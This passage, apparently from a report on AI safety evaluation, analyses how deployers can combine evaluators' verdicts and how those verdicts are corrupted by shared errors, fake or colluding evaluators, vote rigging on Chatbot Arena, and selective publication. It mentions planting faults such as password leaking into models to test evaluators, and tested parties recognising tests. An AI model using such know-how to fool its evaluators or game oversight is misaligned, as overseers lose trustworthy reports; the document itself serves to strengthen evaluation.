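Now suppose A and B run the same software, which is right 70% of the time, so their answers are identical. C works separately and is right 90% of the time. C agrees with each of them on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the items, as before.

| | A and B agree | C agrees with each | Estimated accuracy of A, B, C | True accuracy of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
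| Independent errors | 82% | 66% | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 |
| B copies A | 100% | 66% | 1.0, 1.0, 0.66 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 |

The formula rates the two copies as perfect and the best evaluator as the worst. A deployer who weighted the reports by these estimates would ignore C's fail.

A fourth evaluator can reveal that some evaluators share errors. Let each pair's score be twice its agreement rate minus 1. If all four err independently, the score for A and B times the score for C and D must equal the score for A and C times the score for B and D. Suppose D is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. The two products are then 0.48 and 0.077, so some pair must share errors. But the same mismatch would appear if C and D were the pair with shared errors. When two evaluators give identical answers, it is obvious which pair shares errors, but when their errors only partly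 overlap, it often isn't.

Im's data show how this can go wrong in practice. The simple formula, applied to native scoring, the judge and the rule-based check, gives the check an accuracy of 127%. One reason is that the judge passes almost everything, so it is far more accurate on good conversations than on bad ones. Dawid and Skene's full method allows for that by giving every evaluator two error rates. It fits Im's published figures almost perfectly, and the estimates look reasonable until someone compares them with the human labels for whether the agent handled the task correctly:

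| Evaluator | Accuracy inferred from agreement | Accuracy against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 82% | 82% |
| Rule-based check | 94% | 77% |
| Judge | 74% | 58% |

The good fit is little evidence for the assumptions, because the model has as many unknowns as the data has independent frequencies. The seven unknowns are the share of bad conversations and two error rates for each of the three evaluators. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts, but their frequencies must sum to one, so only seven are independent.

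The method probably overrates the check because the check and the judge both tend to pass conversations in which the agent was right to change the database but got the details wrong. The method treats their agreement as evidence that native scoring raised a false alarm. The nine judges on Kohli's panel also shared errors, and there too the method recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### Newer models of disagreement

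Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, extend the approach to cases where people and language models compare two responses. They estimate a table of error rates for each person and a position bias for each automated judge, which is a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second). To separate position bias from real quality, they show the judge every pair in both orders. If the judge favours one response by 9 to 1 when it comes first and is evenly split when it comes second, the response has a real advantage of 3 to 1. Coming first multiplies those odds by 3, and coming second divides them by 3.

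Changing only the presentation order measures a bias without requiring known answers. A deployer could test for other suspected biases in the same way, for instance by having a judge grade the same transcripts with and without the developer's name. This method wouldn't reveal a danger that the judge overlooks however the transcript is presented.

BayesJudge closely recovered the error rates that Zhang and colleagues had built into artificial data. They also tried it on news summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, using it to predict each person's verdicts from everyone else's.

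| Evidence used | Experts predicted correctly | Crowdworkers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Automated judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

When all the judges were people, the crowdworkers' majority dominated the inferred consensus. Adding GPT-4o-mini as a judge moved the consensus closer to the experts. The verdicts alone can't establish which consensus is right, and Zhang and colleagues could interpret the result only because they knew who the experts were. A deployer with five hasty evaluators and three careful ones would also need outside knowledge of which ones were careful. BayesJudge may be more useful for deciding what to review, since its uncertainty was higher on items where people disagreed more (a correlation of 0.40).

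Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) argue in *STABLEVAL* that finding the true labels and producing stable rankings are different goals. They use Dawid and Skene's probability that a response is correct as its credit, without rounding it to 0 or 1. If losing one annotator moves that probability from 51% to 49%, rounding would cut the response's credit from 1 to 0, while their method cuts it by only 0.02.

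In simulations by Bonagiri and colleagues, Dawid and Skene's method with rounding came closest to the true scores in every setting. But on real judgements of six chatbots by 65 annotators, the unrounded version gave the most stable ranking. When the researchers kept only random subsets of the annotators, a chatbot's rank had an average standard deviation of 0.20 with the unrounded version, 0.22 with rounding and 0.26 with majority voting. On a small medical dataset with two annotators, the unrounded version was the least stable, at 0.59 against 0.50 for each of the others. These differences are small, and the two versions were equally stable in the simulations. The results support treating accuracy and stability as separate goals better than they support a particular method.

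A stable ranking can also be wrong, since leaving out a few annotators won't expose a mistake that all the annotators make. BayesJudge and STABLEVAL both still assume that evaluators err independently given the true answer, so neither solves the problem of evaluators copying each other.

Still, a deployer can borrow the stability test by leaving out one report at a time. In the running example, with independent errors, the probability that the model is safe is 56%. Leaving out C raises it to 90%, and leaving out either A or B lowers it to 30%. When a decision depends this heavily on a single report, the deployer should examine the evaluators more closely.

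### Checking evaluators against outside evidence

The most direct remedy is to have the evaluators grade some items with known answers, and even a few well-chosen items can help a lot. When B copies A, the pair disagrees with C on 34% of the items, and C is right on 27 of every 34. If an expert settled 20 of these disputes, C would be right in about 16, whereas the formula's ratings imply that C would be wrong in all 20.

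The expert should also check some items on which everyone agrees, because checking only disputed items would miss mistakes that all the evaluators share. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges approved 31 of the 50 responses that clinicians also labelled. The stricter of two independent clinicians rejected about a quarter of those 31.

However, experts don't always agree on the answer. Those two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the 50 responses. Im and a colleague at first agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in 65% of conversations. None of the four automatic evaluators did better against their final labels than a rule that always answers "compliant". On questions like these, calibration measures how closely an evaluator follows one panel's reading of the rules. Items with a physical or logical answer, such as whether a piece of malware runs, are a better test.

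Known answers on single items also don't show how often an evaluator reaches the wrong verdict on a whole model. To measure that, someone can plant faults in several models, for example by training them to leak passwords in certain situations, and count how many of those models the evaluator passes. The estimate is imprecise when there are few models. If an evaluator passes 6 of 20 models with planted faults, its true rate of missing them could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. If it also passes 90% of safe models, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be between 1.7 and 6. The test needs to include some safe models, so that false alarms count against the evaluator. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, especially if the evaluator knows it is being tested.

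Re-running a sample of an evaluator's tests takes less work and catches mistakes like the one behind Singapore's maths score, but it doesn't catch flaws in the test's design. Im's judge, for example, was highly consistent but passed all 11 forbidden changes.

The deployer can also compare an evaluator's past claims with what happened after release. This works reasonably well for common problems, such as wrong refunds by a customer-service agent, because evidence soon builds up, but it works badly for rare, severe harms. Suppose two evaluators each test 20 models a year, half of them unsafe. The better evaluator passes 10% of the unsafe models, so one a year reaches the public. The worse one passes 30%, so three do. If each of these released models has a 2% chance of ever causing a severe incident, the better evaluator has an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years, and the worse one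 has a 55% chance. A clean record is therefore only 1.5 times as likely for the better evaluator as for the worse one.

Incidents also provide almost no evidence about false alarms, because nobody can observe whether a model that was never deployed would have been harmless in use. A good record on common harms is weak evidence about rare ones, since an evaluator that predicts wrong refunds well may know little about biological weapons. For the most serious risks, planted faults are probably the best available test of an evaluator, even though using 20 of them leaves a wide range of uncertainty about its reliability.

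## Fake and colluding evaluators

So far, every evaluator in the running example has been honest, though sometimes mistaken. A dishonest evaluator poses a different problem because it can choose which report to falsify and adapt to the deployer's rule for combining reports. Most research on dishonest evaluators comes from online markets and file-sharing networks, where anyone can join and rate anyone else.

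### The main attacks

In a sybil attack, one party creates many false identities that all back the same report. In mutual praise, separate dishonest parties vouch for one another. Smearing means filing false bad reports, perhaps about a competitor. A patient attacker reports honestly until people trust it, then lies once when the stakes are high. In whitewashing, a party that gets caught comes back under a new name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami organise their survey, *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2011), around whitewashing, dishonest feedback and feedback from false identities.

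An evaluator with a bad record can benefit from whitewashing, which means returning under a new name, whenever newcomers get more weight than it does. The later discounting rule in subjective logic keeps a tenth of the belief and disbelief reported by an evaluator with eight wrong verdicts and no right ones, but half of what an unknown evaluator reports. A new name would therefore make the first evaluator's reports count for much more. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, mentions an entry fee as a remedy, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

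In the running example, two passes and a fail gave a 56% chance that the model is safe. Suppose an ally of the developer sets up three organisations, and each reports a pass. If the deployer treats them as independent evaluators, each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 3, and the probability rises to 97%. If the deployer instead assumes a 10% chance that the three are one party that would pass any model, the probability rises to 89%. If the deployer assumes a 50% chance, it rises to 68%.

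Under a veto, the fake passes have no effect, because C's fail still blocks the model. But a veto is much more vulnerable to smearing. If A, B and C had all passed a safe model, one malicious fail from a fourth evaluator would block it. Under Bayes' rule, that fail would lower the probability that the model is safe from 96% to 79%. This would still stop any deployer that considers deploying an unsafe model at least four times as bad as rejecting a safe one.

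With subjective logic, the effect of fake evaluators depends on how the deployer treats evaluators with no record. The original discounting rule ignores them, so false identities have no effect. Under the later rule, a huge number of clean scenarios reported by a new evaluator counts as only about two. An attacker would need 47 such evaluators to raise the projected probability for A, B and C from 85% to 95%. Creating that many would be difficult among testing laboratories but easy on a website with free accounts.

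### Why identities need an authority

The computer scientist John Douceur named the sybil attack in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which considers a network whose members know one another only through messages. A member can learn that two others are distinct in three ways: from a trusted agency, by checking for itself, or by relying on members it has already accepted.

To check for itself, the member can set a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as computing power, and see how many of the others complete it. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. The member must also test everyone at once, or the attacker can reuse the same resources for any number of identities in turn.

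Having accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out false identities. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three colluding members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even an attacker with the resources of one ordinary member can gain extra identities if the honest members run their checks at different times. With 30 honest members and the same three-member rule, it can show a different identity to each group of three and end up with ten. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

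These results assume that messages are the only evidence of a party's identity. A deployer can also visit a laboratory, meet its staff and look up its directors, so the theorem doesn't rule out reliable identities for evaluators, but it does mean that somebody has to do this checking. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. The certifier must ensure that each party has exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks, and must revoke lost or stolen identities.

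### Scores that false identities cannot raise

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that a large class of scores, which they call symmetric, can't be made immune to false identities. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the parties are. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, is symmetric.

An attacker can create a false counterpart for every member of the network and copy all the ratings among the real members to their counterparts. The top-ranked member's counterpart then occupies the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score, and the attacker, who owns the counterpart, has reached the top. No symmetric rule can prevent such gains unless it scores everyone alike. Loiseau notes that this remains true even if the attacker can add only one identity.

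The theorem doesn't apply to scores that start from a particular party, because nobody can copy that party's position. One example is maximum flow, the calculation behind Advogato. All the trust that reaches an attacker's identities must first cross links from outside that group of identities, so the attacker can't raise its own score by creating more.

An attacker can still improve its rank under maximum flow by lowering someone else's score. Suppose the deployer extends 5 units of trust to A and 3 to D, and A extends 4 to D. A's score is 5 and D's is 3 + 4 = 7. If A withdraws its support, D drops to 3 and A moves into first place. PathRank, which ranks parties by their shortest path from the deployer, also avoids this problem, because a party can be on the shortest path only to parties farther from the deployer, which already rank below it.

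These guarantees concern who can gain from false identities, and they don't make the scores accurate. If the deployer trusts A because A once deceived it, every method in this family will pass that trust on. The guarantees also don't cover collusion between real parties who have each earned some trust.

Other researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that more systems could meet. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, accept that false identities will bring some gain and try to limit how much. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, proposes a system with a proven guarantee and criticises the usual protections, such as keeping the algorithm secret or avoiding high-stakes uses. A deployer that publishes its rule for combining reports and uses it for safety decisions has neither protection.

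### Limiting the influence of newcomers

Another approach is to accept reports from anyone but give each newcomer little influence until it has a track record. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami) applies this approach to websites that recommend films, books and other items.

Their algorithm takes ratings in the order they arrive. Each rating changes the system's prediction of how much a user will like an item. When the user later rates the item, the algorithm calculates whether the earlier change made the prediction better or worse. A rater can do no more damage on the next item than the total good it has done so far, plus a small allowance of *c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* identities can therefore do at most *c* net damage in total.

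To apply the limit to safety reports, suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 10, so each newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.1. The deployer measures error by squaring the gap between its predicted probability of safety and the outcome, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. A prediction of 50% has an error of 0.25 whether the model is safe or unsafe. A newcomer's pass can raise this prediction to at most 59%, because a higher one would add more than 0.1 to the error if the model turned out to be unsafe.

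If the model proves safe, the error falls to 0.17 and the newcomer's allowance grows to 0.18. After a second success from the same starting prediction, the newcomer's third pass can count in full and raise the prediction from 50% to 75%. If that third pass is a lie, it adds 0.31 to the error, but the first two passes removed 0.22, so the net damage is just under 0.1, within the limit.

This gives some protection against an evaluator that builds a good record before one dishonest report, but the limit applies to prediction error, not to harm. An evaluator could gain influence through honest reports on two harmless chatbots, then use it in a dishonest report on a model that helps people make weapons. A deployer could keep a separate record for each kind of risk, though each record would take longer to build.

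The limit also makes the deployer ignore some honest information. In the example, an honest newcomer's first pass should have raised the prediction to 75% but raised it only to 59%. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). When *c* is 1, guarding against 100 false identities instead of 10 roughly doubles this bound.

They also prove that any system with the same protection must suffer a loss of this order in the worst case. The system can't distinguish an informed newcomer from a random guesser until it has received many of their ratings, so it has to restrict both. A system that must withstand an unlimited number of false identities would have to discard all information from honest raters.

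The algorithm also requires the true outcome, which may not be known for years when the harm is rare and severe. The evaluator would therefore have to gain its influence by assessing models with planted faults instead.

### A public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is an example of a reputation system with almost none of these protections. It is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains (public ledgers that no single operator controls) and recording feedback about them, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all its registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May, and found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

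The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the feedback came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
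| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The costs in the table are so low because most agents have few ratings. For the median agent on each chain, one more perfect rating was enough to raise the average to 90 out of 100, and it cost only the transaction fee. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. The registry also averages ratings without enforcing a common scale, so a single extreme value can outweigh more than a thousand honest ratings. If the registry used the median instead of the mean, an attacker would need to control about half the ratings to set the result at will.

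Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing the first payment into each reviewer's blockchain account back to its source. A new account usually needs some currency to pay its fees, and the ledger shows who sent it. They treated reviewers with a common source as one group, even if their accounts were on different blockchains. They excluded payments from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because many unrelated people may use the same one.

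This method could flag innocent reviewers. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay their customers from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could appear to share a funder. Tracing the money back through several accounts makes such accidental links more likely. The method could also miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source. The flagged shares are therefore estimates of suspicious funding, and could overstate or understate fraud.

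Other evidence supports the suspicion for the largest groups. Their members moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than separate customers. Some of these reviewers might belong to an honest monitoring service that uses many accounts. A deployer should still count such a service as one reviewer, because all its accounts would repeat its mistakes.

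Among affected agents that still had some feedback after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The decrease on BNB Smart Chain could reflect smearing, or simply automated reviewers that tend to give middling scores.

BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so the 59.2% amounts to 45 accounts, which supplied nearly all the feedback. Without them, more than three-quarters of the rated agents had no score. Detecting false identities can stop a deployer from being misled, but it can't make up for a lack of honest reports.

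### Rigged votes on model leaderboards

False votes can also distort public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by which answers users prefer. Hiding the names is supposed to prevent users from voting for a favourite.

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, about a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. Rui Min and colleagues found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that a few hundred could be enough, based on tests using a record of about 1.7 million past votes. Because Chatbot Arena calculates all the ratings together, a vote between two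 models can also shift the rank of a third.

Yangsibo Huang's team worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. These measures make each false vote more expensive, but they protect less against people who are paid to vote, and not at all against voters who honestly prefer a confident wrong answer.

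### Making manipulation expensive

Two systems try to protect buyers in markets for AI agents without identifying which participants are real. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest buyers can lose. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a false reputation costly to obtain.

In AgentValve, each link between two agents has a capacity, the amount of money one agent will trust the other with. A buyer can pay a seller only if the paths between them have enough free capacity, and the payment reserves that capacity. The system releases the reserved capacity if the buyer is satisfied and permanently removes it if the buyer complains.

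Suppose honest agents have two links to a group of attackers, each with a capacity of $10. The honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk at one time, even if the attackers create thousands of accounts and claim to trust one another with millions. Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 false identities, and the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Because the limit follows from the mathematics, this result shows only that their software applied the rule correctly.

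AgentValve also limits the damage from malicious complaints. An attacker could try to use up the capacity between honest agents by buying from them and complaining each time. But it must first pay honest sellers and give them good feedback to get any capacity into the honest part of the network. The attacker can still do damage, but if paths have at most four links, each dollar paid this way can destroy at most three dollars' worth of capacity among honest agents.

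The scheme depends on a few starting agents that everyone assumes are honest, and on the loss being a sum of money that the system can cap in advance. When a model's passes come from little-known evaluators, a deployer could partly copy the scheme by releasing the model to a few customers first. That would limit the damage from wrong answers given to customers, but it would help much less if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

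Anduin rates sellers from records of past payments. It finds other customers of the sellers that a buyer already uses and checks where else those customers spend money. An attacker can move money between its own accounts for little more than the transaction fees. But to look like a fellow customer, it has to pay a seller that the buyer already uses, and it doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that, in all three versions of their score, an attacker's seller can't score higher than the amount the attacker spends this way.

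The three versions differ in how they add up the evidence. Suppose a buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. One fellow customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. The strictest version gives the new seller a score of 4, because no score can exceed what the buyer has spent. The second counts each fellow customer separately and gives 4 + 1 = 5. The third, called the amplified version, pools the allowances for both customers and gives 8.

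Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on records from x402, a payment system for AI agents. They calculated what an attacker would have to spend to become the top recommendation for all 813 buyers in the test. With the amplified version, the cost was $8,259, or 20% of those buyers' total spending of $41,331. With a common method that counts fellow customers, it was $358. Both methods ranked the buyer's next seller first about 23% of the time.

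The 20% applies only to the most ambitious attack. Getting into the top 25 for every buyer would cost 1.3% of the buyers' spending, and taking first place with the largest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spent. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any seller that the buyer already uses. If it did, it would get back the money it spent there.

Even $8,259 would be trivial to a company with a major AI model to sell. Anduin's protection grows with the amount buyers spend, but a more valuable model creates a stronger temptation to fake a safety report. The test also measured only whether Anduin could predict a buyer's next choice, not whether that choice was good, and many customers may use a careless evaluator because it is fast and cheap.

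### Collusion among named evaluators

A deployer choosing among a few dozen accredited evaluators is much better off than a buyer in an open market. An accreditation body can act as Douceur's central authority by checking who owns each organisation and who works there. It can prevent whitewashing by recording the people in charge as well as the organisation's name. A party might still control two laboratories through separate companies, and the test that Xiong and colleagues applied to blockchain accounts would be useful here. Two laboratories with the same owner or main funder should count as one until they show that they work separately.

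Collusion is a greater worry than fake evaluators, because real organisations with good records can agree to mislead the deployer, and accreditation doesn't reveal such an agreement. The evaluators may want to please a developer that pays them all, or they may have privately agreed not to embarrass one another.

Collusion affects the calculations in the same way as any other shared error, so the deployer can give the colluders' passing verdicts less weight without proving bad faith. But colluders are harder to catch than evaluators with the same faulty software. If the deployer tests evaluators on a model with a planted fault, the software will make the same mistake as before, while colluders who recognise the test can report the fault and go on lying about other models.

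Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with one another could make things worse. A better scheme, called peer prediction, rewards an evaluator according to how well its report predicts another's. With the error rates in the example and even prior odds, an evaluator whose own test was a pass should expect another honest evaluator to pass the model 75% of the time. After a fail, the figure is 37.5%. The scheme attaches these forecasts to the reports and scores them with the Brier rule, which Loiseau also describes:

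score = 1 − (1 − probability given to what the other evaluator reported)²

An evaluator that found a fail can expect a score of 0.77 if it reports the fail and 0.63 if it reports a pass. It therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as the other evaluator is honest and errs independently. Over many models, honest evaluators would average 0.79, but two evaluators that always report a pass would each score 0.94. Loiseau considers such outcomes less likely than honest reporting, but a deployer shouldn't count on that in a small profession where evaluators know each other.

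The deployer can make collusion harder by choosing evaluators at random. Suppose there are 12 accredited evaluators, three of which have a secret pact, and the deployer wants three reports. If the developer chooses the evaluators, it can pick those three. With a random draw, the chance of getting all three is 1 in 220 and the chance of getting at least two is 13%, but the chance of getting at least one is still 62%.

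Which of these figures matters depends on the deployer's rule and the colluders' aim. If a majority decides, the colluders need two of the panel's three places to control the result. If any evaluator can veto, they need all three to guarantee approval of an unsafe model but only one to block a safe one. A deployer that mainly fears false passes should therefore prefer the veto, provided it can deal with false fails.

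Evaluators could also submit their reports before seeing anyone else's, as the auditors do in the TRUST system. This prevents an evaluator from changing its verdict to match the others, but it can't stop evaluators that agreed on their answers in advance. A small chance that another team will repeat the tests is a stronger deterrent, because each colluding evaluator risks its accreditation with every false report.

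### Malicious fail reports

A false fail is often easier to expose than a false pass, because the deployer can try the request that supposedly produced the harmful answer. The deployer would have to repeat the whole search, or at least inspect the full records, to expose a false pass. A deployer that uses a veto should therefore require checkable evidence before a fail permanently blocks a model.

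Failure to reproduce the harmful answer doesn't prove that the evaluator lied. Models can give different answers to the same request. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts will produce only harmless answers, and the deployer would need about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one. The developer may also have changed the model. After OpenAI updated the variant that rarely refused SecureBio's requests, anyone who repeated the test on the new variant would have seen only refusals, and SecureBio's original report could have looked made up.

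The deployer should repeat the test on the same model variant with the same safeguards, and someone other than the developer should keep that variant available. If the result still can't be reproduced, the deployer can ask for the original logs and have a third evaluator run the scenarios.

Evaluators should be penalised for fabricating evidence, but not for honestly reporting a rare failure, even if nobody can reproduce it. Penalising every fail that doesn't hold up, much as AgentValve places a burden on complaints, would teach evaluators to report fewer fails. They would lose influence whenever they raised a false alarm, but would rarely suffer for missing a danger.

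## Who pays the evaluators and which reports are published

A developer can make an unsafe model look safe by paying several honest evaluators to test it and publishing only the favourable results.

### Two passes out of five

Suppose a developer commissions five evaluations and shows the deployer two passes whenever it has them. The evaluators err independently at the usual rates, passing 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. An unsafe model gets no passes 17% of the time and exactly one 36% of the time. In the other 47% of cases, the developer has its two passes. A safe model gets at least two 99.95% of the time, so the two passes have a likelihood ratio of

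0.9995 / 0.4718 ≈ 2.1

If the developer had commissioned only two tests, the ratio would be 9, and a deployer starting from even odds should put the chance that the model is safe at 90%. Because the developer commissioned more than two, the deployer should put it at 68%.

A's and B's results in the running example could be the two favourable ones from such a set, and C could be an academic who tested the model without asking the developer. The odds after C's fail are then 2.1 to 7, a probability of 23% instead of the earlier 56%.

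The more tests the developer hides, the weaker the evidence from the two passes. The likelihood ratio is 4.5 if they come from three tests and 1.2 if they come from ten. If the developer keeps commissioning tests until it has two passes, it will eventually get them whether or not the model is safe, so the ratio falls to 1. This takes an average of 6.7 tests with an unsafe model and 2.2 with a safe one. The cost of the extra tests would hardly deter a company with a valuable model to sell.

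Now suppose the developer has to publish all five results.

| Passes out of five | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that the model is safe, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 3% | 92% |
| 3 | 7% | 13% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 31% | 2.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.05% | 53% | 0.1% |

The developer that showed two passes could have been in any of the first four rows. When every result is public, each verdict counts fully as evidence again, and it no longer matters why the developer stopped testing when it did. This also helps most developers of safe models, because about 92% of safe models get four or five passes, which is much better evidence than two passes shown without the other results.

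Publishing the number of tests might be enough for a deployer to infer the unpublished results. A deployer who knows there were five tests and sees two passes can assume the model failed the other three, so a developer with four passes has a reason to show all four. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) contains a classic version of the argument. The argument doesn't hold if the deployer can't check the number of tests, or if the developer has an innocent reason for keeping a report private.

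Evaluators could make the number checkable by publicly registering each test before they start, with the model version, the requirement and the threshold. Medical researchers already register trials, partly because of selective publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) covers 74 studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 studies, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result. Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, while the agency's figure was 51%.

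A register for AI tests would have to record repairs. If a developer fixes the fault that made a model fail and the new version passes, the pass is evidence about the new version, as with the variant that OpenAI replaced after SecureBio's tests. But if the developer makes a trivial change and tries again, it only gets another chance to pass by luck.

Selection can also make a safe model look dangerous. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that alarming findings do well in the media, which pressures evaluators to look for them. Suppose five evaluators test a model on their own initiative and publish only fails. They would publish at least one fail for 41% of safe models and almost every unsafe one. A deployer that sees a fail and doesn't know how many others appeared should lower the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 29%, rather than to 12.5%. The problem largely disappears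 if the fail comes with an example that the deployer can check.

### Private tests on a leaderboard

Developers have already used private testing to choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues cite this case as evidence that benchmark gaming is an urgent problem.

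If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Trying several versions is also a normal way to develop a product. The bias comes from using the same votes to choose the winner and to report its score, and scoring the chosen variant on fresh votes would remove it. The leaderboard's operators replied that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more tests than another. Even if that is so, readers still need to know how many tests each company submitted.

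### Shopping for credit ratings

Finance has dealt with this problem for longer. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and an issuer can often get several provisional ratings and publish the best. Skreta and Veldkamp modelled this in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Every agency in their model is honest and unbiased, yet the published ratings are too high on average. The bias is worse for complex assets, because the agencies' estimates differ more and the highest one is further from the truth. Safety evaluations of an AI model probably differ at least as much as ratings of a complex asset.

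Adding evaluators doesn't help if the developer chooses which ones count. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro showed that competition between rating agencies can make the market less efficient because it gives issuers more opportunities to shop for favorable ratings.

The evidence from real ratings is mixed. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) studied mortgage-backed securities. Below the top grade, AAA, securities with a single rating lost more than those with several, as one would expect if issuers had suppressed the pessimistic ratings. The study found no sign of shopping among AAA securities. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite pattern in bundles of debt, where AAA portions rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that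 the agencies raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor was more lenient. Publishing every report wouldn't correct this kind of error, because the reports are too favourable.

Payment alone can affect a rating. S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began to charge issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

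### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that different terms can improve audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

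- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff revisited some plants to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 59 violating plants passed. A pass therefore raised the chance that a plant met the limit only from 41% to 44%.

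Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

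Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, their results can't show how much each one contributed. The back-checks, in which a second team measured the smoke from the same chimney, may be the hardest change to copy for AI because there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is safe. The nearest substitutes are rerunning evaluations and planting faults for evaluators to find. Factory owners also had reason to fear the regulator once it had accurate readings, whereas the authorities often have no power to penalise an AI developer over a bad report.

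### What the present terms cover

AI developers still do most of the testing of their own models and often choose the outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund evaluators that test their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

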